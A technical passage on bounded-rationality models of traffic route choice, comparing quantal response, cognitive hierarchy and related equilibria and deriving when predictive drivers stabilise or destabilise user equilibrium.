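A falling response curve can cross the 45-degree line only once, but applying it twice gives a curve that can cross three times. Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, found the same pattern with two drivers who choose between two routes. Each driver keeps an estimate of every route's travel time, updates it after using that route, and makes a logit choice based on the estimates, without predicting the other's choice.

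The response curve applies twice here because each driver responds to the other. If the first driver uses a route more, the second learns to use it less, which leads the first to use it even more. With two identical drivers, there is always one equilibrium in which both choose with the same probabilities. Dumett and Cominetti prove that if the response curve is steep enough there, this equilibrium becomes unstable and two stable ones appear. In one, the first driver mostly takes one route and the second driver mostly takes the other. In the other equilibrium, the drivers' routes are swapped.

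The main difference is whether the drivers' beliefs are correct. Dumett and Cominetti's drivers have correct estimates at every equilibrium, because they adjust each estimate with experience until it matches the average travel time. Their two uneven equilibria divide the roads sensibly, and a driver who knew the other's habits would have no reason to change. At the uneven equilibria on the identical roads, the 1-step players' forecast is off by 36 percentage points every day, and a correct forecast would send most of them to the other road.

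## How these equilibria differ from quantal response equilibrium

At a logit equilibrium, and at a fixed point of the repeated model with logit responses, some drivers take the worse road and the overall split stays the same from day to day. The difference lies in what drivers expect. On the unequal roads, where the costs are 1 + 2x and 2(1 − x), a logit equilibrium satisfies two conditions:

x = R(π, θ)

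π = x

Here R is the logit response to the share π that drivers expect on road 1. The condition π = x rules out wrong forecasts, and cognitive hierarchy models drop it.

### Noisy choices and correct beliefs

McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium applies the same two conditions to any game with a finite number of players and options. The logit formula is the usual response rule, but the theory allows others. Under a "regular" rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, an option becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better options are more likely than worse ones.

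Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) note in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* that every such game has at least one logit equilibrium at any θ. When a game has several, researchers usually follow the path of equilibria that starts from random choice at θ = 0. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the equilibria, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling θ.

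Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, criticise the assumption of correct beliefs and quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." They find it inconsistent to assume that players who make mistakes can find an equilibrium that even a perfectly rational player could only approximate numerically. Quantal response equilibrium also requires everyone to hold the same exact forecast, and any error in it changes what they choose. Such errors often matter less in Nash equilibrium, because the same option can be best for a range of forecasts.

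This objection is stronger for a game played once than for commuting. A driver who sees yesterday's split doesn't need to solve any equations, because once traffic has settled, that split is a correct forecast. The 0-step players use it without thinking about anyone else. In the repeated model, the drivers who can keep making wrong forecasts are those who think further ahead.

### Where the forecast comes from

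The models replace π = x with different forecasts. With logit responses and no predicted inertia, three of them are:

- noisy level 1, in a one-shot game: π = 1/2
- noisy level 2, in a one-shot game: π = R(1/2, θ)
- 1-step player, in repeated play: π₁ = R(x, θ̂)

The one-shot forecasts start from an even split and use no information about actual traffic, so we can calculate them in order. In the repeated model, the 1-step forecast depends on x, which depends on what 1-step players do, so we have to solve for a fixed point. Only behaviour has to be consistent at that fixed point, so π₁ need not equal x.

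| Model | Noise in choices | Beliefs about others' choices | Starting rule | Needs a fixed point | Number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | None | Correct | None | Yes | One on either pair of roads |
| Logit equilibrium | Yes | Correct | None | Yes | At least one; exactly one on either pair of roads |
| One-shot cognitive hierarchy | Only at level 0 | Usually wrong | Random level 0 | No | One |
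| Repeated model, cost-seeking | None | Correct at user equilibrium; higher steps can be wrong elsewhere | Last round | Yes | At least one, sometimes several |
| Repeated model, logit | Yes | Correct for 0-step players; higher steps can be wrong | Last round | Yes | At least one, sometimes several |

The starting rule matters less in repeated play than in a one-shot game, because the first day's split affects where traffic ends up only if traffic can settle at more than one equilibrium.

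### Five answers for the unequal roads

The noisy models in the next table all use θ = 1. In the over-predicting equilibrium from the previous section, half the drivers are 0-step players and half are 1-step players with θ̂ = 3.

| Model | Share expected on road 1 | Share who take road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 25% | 25% |
| Logit equilibrium | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Noisy level 1 | 50% | 26.9% |
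| Noisy level 2 | 26.9% | 48.1% |
| Over-predicting equilibrium | 48.3% (0-step), 5.8% (1-step) | 48.3% |

Noisy level 1 comes closest to user equilibrium, although its players make mistakes and have a badly wrong forecast, because these two errors nearly cancel out. The players expect a crowd on road 1, which keeps them off it, while noise pushes them back towards an even split.

Noisy level 2 and the over-predicting equilibrium give almost the same split for different reasons. At noisy level 2, every driver takes road 1 with probability 48.1%. In the over-predicting equilibrium, 28.3% of 0-step players and 68.3% of 1-step players take it. The over-predicting equilibrium lasts, but the level 2 result describes only one round, because drivers who saw 48.1% on road 1 would have no reason to forecast 26.9% again.

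### From quantal response to cognitive hierarchy

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, connect the two approaches by letting players differ in sensitivity and in what they believe about other people's sensitivity. In the most general version, subjective quantal response equilibrium, a driver with sensitivity θ takes road 1 with probability

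P(θ) = R(π(θ), θ)

where the forecast is

π(θ) = ∫ P(s) f(s | θ) ds.

The function f(s | θ) is this driver's estimate of how common each sensitivity s is. Drivers may be wrong about how many people have each sensitivity, but they know how someone with any given sensitivity would choose. Rogers and colleagues still call this an equilibrium because everyone understands everyone else's strategy in that sense.

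If drivers know the true distribution, so that f(s | θ) = f(s), the result is heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium. All drivers then make the same correct forecast, though some respond to it more sharply than others. If they also have the same sensitivity, the model reduces to the ordinary logit equilibrium.

In truncated quantal response equilibrium, drivers know the relative numbers of less sensitive people but can't imagine anyone above some limit B(θ), which rises with their own sensitivity. Their belief is

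f(s | θ) = f(s) / F(B(θ)) for s up to B(θ)

and zero above it, where F(B(θ)) is the true share of people at or below the limit. Rogers and colleagues offer several reasons for such a limit. A player who could work out what a more sensitive person would do would usually want to copy it. Imagining more types also takes effort that may bring little benefit, and overconfidence is a further reason, as in cognitive hierarchy theory.

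The belief formula is nearly the same as in cognitive hierarchy theory, with sensitivity in place of thinking steps. To get from one model to the other, Rogers and colleagues allow only evenly spaced sensitivities, 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and give a level k player sensitivity kδ. They set the limit B just below each player's own sensitivity, so players imagine only lower levels. Level 0 then chooses at random, level 1 responds noisily to level 0, and level 2 responds less noisily to a mixture of both. Because each level responds only to those below it, the model no longer requires a fixed point.

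As the spacing δ grows without limit, everyone above level 0 approaches a best response, while level 0 remains random. If the shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the limit is the original cognitive hierarchy model. Rogers and colleagues prove that for almost every finite game and almost every average level τ, the choice probabilities of the two models become as close as we like once δ is large enough.

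The limit can be far away, as the next table shows by applying their construction to the unequal roads with τ = 1.5. Half of level 0 drivers take road 1 in every row.

| Spacing δ | Level 1 on road 1 | Level 2 on road 1 | Level 3 on road 1 | All drivers on road 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.1% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 41.5% | 17.0% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 86.3% | under 0.1% | 33.0% |
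| 10 | under 0.1% | 98.2% | under 0.1% | 35.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 0% | 36.3% |

At δ = 1, the levels behave much alike. The sharp alternation between roads typical of cognitive hierarchy appears only when players make few mistakes. If drivers had the same mixture of sensitivities as in the δ = 1 row but knew the true distribution, 35.6% of them would take road 1, so their wrong beliefs reduce the share to 32.0%.

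The θ̂ of the repeated model is also a belief about other people's sensitivity, but it works differently from the corresponding belief in the simplest case of subjective equilibrium. Suppose every driver in that case has θ = 1 but believes that everyone else has θ = 3 and shares this belief. They would expect the logit equilibrium for θ = 3, with 31.5% of traffic on road 1, and 43.6% of drivers would actually take it. The drivers they imagine are too sensitive, but they anticipate one another's choices. A 1-step player with θ̂ = 3 imagines drivers who react sharply to yesterday's split without anticipating anyone else's reaction, so in the over-predicting equilibrium she expects only 5.8% of traffic on road 1.

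Subjective equilibrium is loose enough to include this case too, but only if the 1-step player has odd beliefs. She must think that everyone else expects 48.3% of traffic on road 1, and that by acting on this expectation they will reduce it to 5.8%. She therefore thinks everyone else's expectation is wrong, although the 0-step players' expectation is correct.

### Noise that grows with depth

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed a different compromise, noisy introspection, in 2004. Players reason about what others will do, what others expect, and so on without a fixed cut-off, but each further layer is noisier. In the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, layer k satisfies

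sₖ = R(sₖ₊₁, θ/tᵏ)

with t greater than 1. Here s₀ is the driver's own probability of taking road 1, s₁ is the share she expects there, s₂ is the share she thinks others expect, and so on. Deep enough in the chain, the sensitivity is almost zero and the answer is close to 50% whatever lies beyond it. We can therefore start there and work back, and the result is always unique.

With θ = 1 and t = 2, the last four values on the unequal roads are 47.1%, 44.5%, 40.4% and 35.1%. The last two mean that a driver expects 40.4% of traffic on road 1 and takes it with probability 35.1%. When t is very large, drivers expect others to choose at random, so they take road 1 with probability 26.9%, as in noisy level 1. As t approaches 1, this probability approaches the logit equilibrium value of 37.6%. Noisy introspection thus relaxes the assumption of correct beliefs gradually, without dividing people into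 levels.

Sensitivity also declines with depth in the Quantal Hierarchy model, which Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, built from information theory. Its sensitivity at depth k is θdᵏ, where d lies between 0 and 1. But it represents reasoning as a sequence of moves, in which players weigh payoffs against the mental cost of departing from a default choice. At depth k, the probability of choosing a is

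f(a) = (1/Zₖ) · p(a) · Zₖ₊₁^(1/d) · exp(θdᵏU(a)).

The default probability p(a) is usually the same for every option, and U(a) is the payoff at this stage. Zₖ₊₁ summarises the value of what follows if the player chooses a, and dividing by Zₖ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

When θ is finite, people do not always choose the best option, and when d is below 1, they do not expect others to be as capable as themselves. With d = 1 and equal defaults, the model reduces to a logit form of quantal response equilibrium for games with several moves. If θ is also infinite, players reason backward perfectly from the end of the game.

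Evans and Prokopenko give the example of a player who asks for a percentage of a pie, which a "fairness calculator" then accepts or refuses. Accepting a request for a% earns the calculator 100 − a, refusing earns it 50, and a refused player gets nothing. With unlimited θ and d = 1, the player asks for 49%. With d = 0, she ignores the calculator's response and asks for everything. If she chooses perfectly but thinks the calculator responds with a sensitivity of only 0.1, her best request is 39%, because the calculator is less likely to refuse a smaller request by mistake.

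### Expecting to meet people like oneself

Players in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that everyone else reasons fewer steps than they do. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) relaxes this assumption with a model called NLK. An NLK player believes that each other player is naive with probability λ and is otherwise another NLK player, and she chooses the best response to that mixture. The model gives level 1 play at λ = 1 and Nash equilibrium at λ = 0.

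On the unequal roads, suppose that naive drivers split evenly and that a share z of NLK drivers take road 1. NLK drivers then expect a share λ/2 + (1 − λ)z of all traffic there. They use both roads only if this equals 1/4, so

z = (1/4 − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is at most 1/2. Above that, naive drivers alone would overcrowd road 1, and all NLK drivers avoid it. Since z appears in their own forecast, the model needs a fixed point, unlike level-k.

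The true share of naive drivers, ρ, can differ from λ. At λ = 0.2, 18.75% of NLK drivers take road 1. If a fifth of drivers are naive, 25% of all drivers take road 1, because the NLK drivers leave just enough room for the naive ones. If nobody is naive, the total is 18.75%, and if 40% are naive, it is 31.25%. The evidence on which error is more likely is mixed. Levin and Zhang cite many psychological studies in which people overestimate how many others are like themselves, and a few that found the opposite bias or none.

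When players expect to meet others of their own kind, several equilibria also become possible again. In the game of chicken that Levin and Zhang use, two Doves get 30 each and two Hawks get nothing. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 70 and the Dove gets 20. Level 1 plays Hawk, level 2 plays Dove, and the pattern keeps alternating at higher levels. NLK players both play Hawk if λ is above 2/3. Below that, there are two equilibria in which one plays Hawk and the other Dove, and a third in which both randomise.

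NLK closely resembles a model in the family described by Rogers and colleagues, in which truncated players recognise their own type and have unlimited sensitivity. In that model, 1-step players best-respond to a mixture of random players and players like themselves. Truncated players know the true ratio of these two groups, whereas in NLK λ can be any number.

### Agreeing on the ranking

Instead of choosing a particular error in beliefs, Goeree and Louis ask which errors would make no difference. In an M equilibrium, people choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs rank those payoffs in the same order as the actual choices do. In symbols,

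rank(choices) ⊆ rank(payoffs given beliefs) = rank(payoffs given actual choices)

where the symbol ⊆ deals with ties. This relaxes both parts of quantal response equilibrium. Beliefs can be wrong and can differ between players, and the model doesn't specify how much more often people choose the better option.

On the unequal roads, the M equilibrium is a range instead of a single number. It covers all shares of traffic on road 1 from 25% to 50%, together with any forecast above 25%. Road 1 is the worse road when it has more than 25% of traffic, so fewer than half the drivers should take it. Its share can't be below 25%, because it would then be the better road and more than half should take it.

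All the models in the table of five answers predict shares within that range, but the forecasts exclude one of them. A 1-step player in the over-predicting equilibrium expects 5.8% of traffic on road 1 and wrongly concludes that it is the better road, so her error is harmful.

The range that M equilibrium allows can be too wide. In a game from *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), one option pays $10 and the other pays nothing, yet M equilibrium allows almost half the players to choose the option that pays nothing. It also requires players to rank bad options correctly, which seems an unnecessary effort. S equilibrium requires agreement only about the best option and adds a parameter that limits how often players choose anything else. If players choose the worse road less than half as often as the better one, the range on the unequal roads shrinks to between 25% and 33.3%.

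### Telling noise from shallow prediction

Suppose we know only that 48.3% of drivers take road 1. The over-predicting equilibrium fits, but so does a logit equilibrium with θ = 0.07, in which drivers forecast traffic perfectly and barely respond to costs. A level-k model also fits, with 48.3% of drivers at level 2 and the rest at level 1.

Goeree and García-Pola note that a level-k model can match any choice frequency in a simple game of this kind if the share of players at each level is unrestricted. They also cite a proof by Philip Haile and colleagues that quantal response equilibrium, as McKelvey and Palfrey first defined it, can't be falsified if the errors can take any form. Restrictions make both models testable. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, level-k puts between 37.5% and 50% of drivers on road 1, whereas regular quantal response equilibria cover 25% to 50%. A share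 of 30% would then rule out level-k but not quantal response, while 48.3% is consistent with both.

Changing the costs is more informative, provided that people's sensitivity stays the same. Suppose a toll raises the fixed cost of road 1 from 1 to 3. Road 2 is now better however traffic splits, so anyone who takes road 1, whatever they forecast, must be making a mistake or have a reason outside the model. The logit equilibrium with θ = 0.07 still predicts that about 45% of drivers take road 1, while the over-predicting model with θ = 1 and θ̂ = 3 predicts only 20%. Levin and Zhang concede that their own model can't explain why people choose options that are worse whatever others do.

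The same toll can distinguish a belief that some people are at level 0 from a belief that level 1 players have low sensitivity. In Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, level 2 players may misjudge the sensitivity of level 1 players. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that a low believed sensitivity can also represent a belief that some people are at level 0. Before the toll, a level 2 driver who expects 40% of others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, with θ = 1, forecasts 36.1% on road 1. A driver who expects only level 1 players with a sensitivity of 0.57 makes the same forecast. After the toll, the first driver forecasts 22.8% and the second 15.3%.

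Some games can reject correct beliefs from choices alone. In one of Goeree and García-Pola's games, two players each choose red, blue or yellow, with these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Other chooses red | Other chooses blue | Other chooses yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Blue | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Yellow | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Blue cannot be the most common choice in any regular quantal response equilibrium. If it were, yellow would pay more than red, so people would choose yellow more often than red. Yellow would then also pay more than blue, so people would choose it more often than blue. In the experiment, however, 88% of choices were blue. Players had a reason to choose blue if they thought red was slightly more likely than yellow, and their average forecasts were 25% for red and 23% for yellow.

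Other games can provide evidence against shallow reasoning. In some of Stahl and Wilson's games, no number of reasoning steps leads to the equilibrium option. When Rogers and colleagues repeated one of these games, 63% of choices were the equilibrium option, a result that a logit equilibrium can reproduce but cognitive hierarchy cannot.

Listing the same option twice in a game offers a further test. A logit response gives each copy its own probability, which raises their combined probability. A player who chooses the best option has no reason to choose an option more often because it is listed twice. In a matching-pennies game where one of the first player's two options appeared twice, 78% of first players chose the other option. The best-fitting logit equilibrium predicted 51%, and cognitive hierarchy predicted 73%.

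In repeated play, records of individual drivers would also help distinguish these equilibria from quantal response equilibrium. If beliefs are correct, as in quantal response equilibrium, every driver knows that road 1 is slower when it has 48.3% of traffic, so no driver should take it on more than half of all days, however insensitive they are to travel time. In the over-predicting equilibrium, 1-step players take it on about 68% of days. Noise alone would be a poor explanation for a group of people who regularly take the slower road, though a preference for its scenery could still explain their choice.

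### What forecasts would add

The explanations would be easier to tell apart if drivers also reported how much traffic they expected. In the logit equilibrium with θ = 0.07, everyone forecasts 48.3% on road 1, whereas in the over-predicting equilibrium, half forecast 48.3% and half forecast 5.8%. Comparing forecasts with choices would also show how noisy the choices are. In the over-predicting equilibrium, drivers who forecast 48.3% expect road 1 to cost 0.93 more than road 2, and 28.3% of them take it. Those who forecast 5.8% expect it to cost 0.77 less, and 68.3% take it. Both choice rates imply θ = 1.

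Estimating θ̂ is harder because the estimate depends on how much inertia drivers expect from others. A forecast of 5.8% after a day at 48.3% implies a θ̂ of 3 if drivers expect no inertia, but about 5 if they expect others to move only 90% of the way. Only forecasts after days with different splits could distinguish these cases.

Goeree and Louis collected such forecasts in laboratory games by asking players to mark on a slider how likely each of their opponent's options was. Players won a prize if their mark was closer to the actual choice than at least one of two random points, so their best strategy was to answer honestly. They played five versions of matching pennies, with a new opponent in each of eight rounds. The payoffs differed between versions, but Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and level-k each predicted the same behavior in all five. Players' choices and beliefs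 nevertheless differed between versions. Players also disagreed with one another, and their beliefs did not match actual choices.

In every game that Goeree and García-Pola report, players' forecasts of others' choices differed significantly from both the correct beliefs that quantal response equilibrium assumes and the beliefs that level-k assumes. Yet 78% of the forecasts implied the same best option as the actual choices did, so most errors did not change which option was best.

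Evidence of this kind is thinner for route choice. Shen and colleagues report that more than a third of the participants interviewed after the online experiment behind their model described weighing routes by what others would do. These accounts support the idea that drivers anticipate one another, but we can't tell from them what split of traffic the drivers expected or whether they kept expecting it after it failed to appear.

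## When prediction steadies behaviour and when it unsettles it

User equilibrium is always a fixed point when drivers switch to routes they predict will be faster, but traffic stays near it only if small imbalances shrink. If a burst water main puts a few extra drivers on one road, whether that imbalance shrinks depends on how other drivers react and how strongly they expect one another to react. Prediction can steady traffic that would otherwise swing between roads, but it can also push traffic away from an equilibrium it would otherwise have stayed near.

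### What happens to a small imbalance

Suppose the share of drivers on road 1 is above its user equilibrium level by a small amount d. Road 1's cost is then 2ωd higher than road 2's, where ω measures how steeply costs rise with traffic. If cost rises linearly with traffic on both roads, ω is the average of the two slopes, so it is 2 for the unequal roads.

The 0-step players respond by moving γωd of traffic off road 1. The 1-step players expect a move of γ̂ωd, which would leave an imbalance of (1 − γ̂ω)d. They respond to that forecast by moving γω(1 − γ̂ω)d off road 1, or onto it if the expression is negative. The next day's imbalance is therefore

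d′ = d − γωd − γω(1 − γ̂ω)d = (γγ̂ω² − 2γω + 1)d.

The imbalance shrinks if the multiplier in brackets is between −1 and 1.

A larger network has several values of ω, one for each independent way of shifting traffic between routes. They are the eigenvalues of the table of cost slopes, after removing any shift that would change the total number of drivers. Shen and colleagues prove that with 0-step and 1-step players, user equilibrium is stable if and only if

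|γγ̂ω² − 2γω + 1| < 1

for every positive ω. They assume that each group has some drivers on every route, and that the table of cost slopes is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The second assumption holds if the delay on each stretch of road rises with its own traffic and depends on nothing else. Inertia only scales the sensitivities down under these assumptions, so they set α and α̂ to 1.

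The table applies the formula to the unequal roads, starting with 26% of drivers on road 1 instead of 25%. The moves are in percentage points of all drivers.

| γ | γ̂ | 0-step move | 1-step forecast | 1-step move | Road 1 next day | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | no 1-step players | −2.4 | – | – | 23.6% | −1.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | −2.4 | 25.5% | −1.2 | 22.4% | −2.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 24.8% | +0.48 | 24.08% | −0.92 |
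| 1.2 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 23.6% | +3.36 | 26.96% | 1.96 |
| 0.25 | no 1-step players | −0.5 | – | – | 25.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | −0.5 | 23.9% | +0.55 | 26.05% | 1.05 |

With γ = 1.2 and no prediction, drivers overshoot by more each day, until road 1 alternates between 0% and 60% of traffic. If 1-step players join with γ̂ = 0.6, they expect a slight overshoot and move a little traffic the other way, just enough to make the imbalance shrink. At γ̂ = 0.25, they expect road 1 to stay too busy, so they leave it as well and make the overshoot worse.

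In the last row, the 0-step players react gently and would settle on their own. But the 1-step players expect many players to leave road 1, so slightly more of them move there than 0-step players leave. The same road stays more crowded, and the imbalance grows by 5% a day.

### How much under-prediction is mild?

For a single ω, rearranging the stability condition gives the range of γ̂ that works:

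2/ω − 2/(γω²) < γ̂ < 2/ω.

On the unequal roads with γ = 1.2, user equilibrium is stable when γ̂, the 1-step players' estimate of others' sensitivity, is between 0.58 and 1. The upper limit does not depend on γ, so whether players overestimate or underestimate sensitivity does not by itself determine stability. The equilibrium is stable when γ = 0.25 and γ̂ = 0.95, an almost fourfold overestimate, but unstable when γ = 1.2 and γ̂ = 1.1, an underestimate.

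Shen and colleagues conclude that over-prediction makes the stability condition stricter and mild under-prediction relaxes it. They compare ranges of ω to see how steeply costs can rise before user equilibrium becomes unstable. If γ̂ is between γ/2 and γ, the stable range runs without a break from 0 to 2/γ̂, longer than the range of 0 to 2/γ for 0-step players alone.

If γ̂ is below γ/2, the stable range of ω splits in two. With γ = 1.2 and γ̂ = 0.25, user equilibrium is stable when ω is below 0.94 or between 7.06 and 8. Shen and colleagues note that the two pieces together are longer than the original range, which ended at 1.67. This does not help most networks much, because the upper piece is useful only if no ω falls in the gap. The unequal roads have ω = 2, which is in the gap.

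The upper limit probably also explains why no run reached user equilibrium in the three-route simulations at γ̂ = 2.5. Once γ̂ exceeds 2 divided by the largest ω, user equilibrium is unstable at any γ. Other equilibria appear at lower values of γ̂, so over some range of γ̂ traffic can return to user equilibrium after a small disturbance but settle elsewhere after a large one.

### When prediction is accurate

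If γ̂ = γ, the multiplier becomes (1 − γω)², the square of the multiplier for 0-step players alone. Adding 2-step players makes it the cube. Squaring or cubing a number never moves it into or out of the range between −1 and 1, so Shen and colleagues conclude that thinking further ahead does not affect stability when people judge others' sensitivity correctly, whatever the share of each group.

The powers appear because the groups in effect take turns. The 1-step players correctly predict how much traffic the 0-step players will move, then respond to the resulting traffic as 0-step players would the next day. One day with two groups therefore changes total traffic exactly as two days with one group would, and one day with three groups changes it as three days with one group would.

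This also explains why instability looks different with two groups. A single group at γ = 1.2 crosses the equilibrium every day. Two groups skip every other step of that swing, so the imbalance grows on one side of the equilibrium. Suppose 60% of drivers are 0-step players and 40% are 1-step players, and 26% of each group starts on road 1. Road 1's total share goes from 26% to 27.0%, 28.8%, 33.3% and then 40%, where it stops in the mixed state described earlier.

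Shen and colleagues found the same contrast on a network with two origin-destination pairs, each with four routes and 90 units of traffic. They calculated a threshold of γ ≈ 0.79 from the cost functions, which is 2 divided by the largest ω. They started traffic slightly away from user equilibrium, with γ̂ = γ, and compared a population of only 0-step players with one of 40% 0-step and 60% 1-step players.

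At γ = 0.78, both populations returned to user equilibrium. At γ = 0.8, the 0-step players oscillated around it permanently, while the mixed population moved away and settled at another equilibrium. The change is slow because γ is close to the threshold, which puts the multiplier for one group only slightly below −1.

They also varied γ and γ̂ separately in steps of 0.05. Every combination with γ̂ above 0.79 was unstable. Moderate under-prediction restored stability at some values of γ above 0.79, but severe under-prediction caused instability at some values below 0.79. Over-prediction did not cause instability as long as γ̂ stayed below 0.79, as the formula for a single ω suggests.

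### When a group has left a road

The formulas assume that each group has drivers on every road. After a disturbance, however, traffic on each road may return to its old level but with a different mix of drivers. If one group no longer uses a road, the equilibrium can be much more fragile.

In the unequal-roads example with γ = γ̂ = 0.75, the multiplier is 0.25 if both groups use both roads, and user equilibrium is very stable. Now suppose that the 25% of drivers on road 1 are all 1-step players, and another 1% join them. Road 1 has no 0-step players to leave it, but the 1-step players still expect some to leave. They therefore forecast 24.5% of drivers on road 1, and 1-step players making up another 0.75% of drivers switch to it. The imbalance grows from 1 percentage point to 1.75.

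Shen and colleagues tested a case like this on the eight-route network, with no 0-step players on one route and everyone adjusting halfway each day. Their numerical eigenvalues showed that the equilibrium was stable at γ = 0.81 but not at 0.82. If every group had used every route, the same inertia would have raised the threshold to about 1.58. Traffic may therefore be close to instability when some groups are missing from some routes, even if it is well within the stable range according to the general formula.

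### Splitting one group into two

The claim that the shares do not matter holds only because, in the cost-seeking version, a group moves the same amount of traffic whatever its size. Suppose everyone on the unequal roads is a 0-step player with γ = 0.6. If road 1 starts at 26%, 1.2% of all drivers leave it, and its share falls to 24.8% the next day. The multiplier is −0.2, so traffic soon settles.

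If the same drivers are divided into two groups by odd and even number plates, both groups see the same costs and follow the same rule, so each moves 1.2%. Road 1 falls to 23.6% and the multiplier is 1 − 2γω = −1.4. The model now predicts that traffic will swing further each day, even though the drivers' reasoning hasn't changed.

Adding a group of 1-step players at the same γ therefore both introduces prediction and doubles the population's capacity to react. At γ̂ = 0, the 1-step players expect nobody to move, so they behave like 0-step players. If prediction were the only change, the multiplier would then be 1 − γω, as it is for 0-step players alone, but the formula gives 1 − 2γω.

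The remedy is to multiply each group's γ by its share of the population, so that drivers who face the same predicted costs are equally likely to switch. This alternative is a new calculation, not part of Shen and colleagues' model. The 0-step players now move p₀γωd off road 1 and the 1-step players move p₁γω(1 − γ̂ω)d. Since p₀ + p₁ = 1, the multiplier is

1 − γω + p₁γγ̂ω².

Splitting a group in two no longer changes anything, and the share of 1-step players now matters. The next table compares the two versions on the unequal roads at γ = 1.2, where 0-step players on their own have a multiplier of −1.4.

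| γ̂ | Original model, any shares | Scaled, 10% 1-step | Scaled, 40% 1-step | Scaled, 60% 1-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −1.28 | −0.92 | −0.68 |
| 0.6 | −0.92 | −1.11 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.96 | −0.82 | 0.90 | 2.06 |

In the scaled version, accurate prediction does affect stability. At γ̂ = 1.2, user equilibrium is stable if between 7% and 42% of drivers are 1-step players. Below 7%, too little traffic moves the other way to stop the overshoot, and above 42%, the 1-step players outweigh the 0-step players and traffic concentrates on one road. The threshold for γ is the same as without prediction only if exactly half the drivers are 1-step players. A smaller share raises it and a larger one lowers it.

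Severe under-prediction no longer does harm, because the term that prediction adds to the multiplier is never negative. Even if 1-step players expect too little movement, they cannot make the overshoot worse than it would be without them. In the original model, the doubled reaction caused that harm.

Strong over-prediction can still unsettle behaviour, but the limit on γ̂ is now 1/(p₁ω) instead of 2/ω. On the unequal roads, the limit is 1 if half the drivers are 1-step players and 2.5 if a fifth are, so strong over-prediction does little damage when only a few drivers do it.

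Scaling does not move the equilibria of a population of 0-step and 1-step players, because γ does not appear in the equilibrium condition. Scaling changes only how traffic approaches the equilibria or moves away from them. With two groups of equal size, halving γ in the original model has the same effect as scaling. If the groups differ in size, each needs its own γ, in proportion to its size.

### Shares and inertia when choice is noisy

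Shen and colleagues note that the groups' shares affect stability in the logit version but not in the cost-seeking version. This is because only the logit version scales each group's move by its size.

Let ρ be the factor by which a small imbalance would change in one day if everyone were a 0-step player without inertia. It is never positive, and on the unequal roads at θ = 1 it is −0.94. If θ̂ = θ, a 1-step player expects an imbalance of d to become m₁d, and a 2-step player expects it to become m₂d, where

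m₁ = 1 − α̂ + α̂ρ

m₂ = 1 − α̂ + α̂ρ(q₀ + q₁m₁).

The multiplier for the whole population, which Shen and colleagues call ψ, is

ψ = 1 − α + αρ(p₀ + p₁m₁ + p₂m₂).

Multiplied out, this is their cubic polynomial in ρ:

ψ = αα̂²p₂q₁ρ³ + αα̂(p₁ + p₂ − α̂p₂q₁)ρ² + α(1 − α̂ + α̂p₀)ρ + 1 − α.

The logit equilibrium is stable if ψ is between −1 and 1 for every ρ in the network. This condition is derived only for θ̂ = θ. When θ̂ ≠ θ, the algebra is much harder and the logit equilibrium is usually not a fixed point anyway.

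If ρ is between −1 and 0, the equilibrium is stable for any mix of players, because no group expects the imbalance to grow and so none reacts by more than the original imbalance. Prediction and inertia matter to stability when ρ is below −1, where 0-step players without inertia would overshoot by more each day.

Take ρ = −3, which the unequal roads reach at a θ of about 3.5. With only 0-step and 1-step players, the formula gives these stable mixes:

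| Actual adjustment rate α | Predicted adjustment rate α̂ | Stable share of 0-step players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% to 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% to 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% to 100% |

Actual inertia limits the overshoot caused by too many 0-step players, so it raises the upper limit. When there are too many 1-step players, however, it only delays the pile-up of traffic on one road. Predicted inertia prevents the pile-up because 1-step players who expect others to move slowly have less reason to join the crowded road. But these players also do less to offset an overshoot, so the upper limit falls from 83% to 67% if the inertia they expect does not exist.

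Misjudging inertia has effects similar to misjudging sensitivity. Shen and colleagues compare the stable range of ρ with and without 1-step players. When everyone adjusts halfway, adding 1-step players who know this widens the range if they make up less than two thirds of the population. If they instead believe that others have no inertia, they must make up less than one third to widen it.

When 1-step players are rare, or expect very little adjustment, the stable range can again have a gap. Shen and colleagues compare this to severe under-prediction in the cost-seeking version. But this gap lies entirely where 0-step players alone would already be unstable, so under-prediction doesn't make any stable case unstable. The scaled cost-seeking rule behaves the same way.

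### Balanced populations

Shen and colleagues tested how 2-step players affect stability by checking every mix of the three groups in steps of 0.1 percentage points, for ρ = −3, −6 and −9 and adjustment rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with α̂ = α. At low adjustment rates, populations balanced across the three groups were more likely to be stable than those with a very large or very small share of any group.

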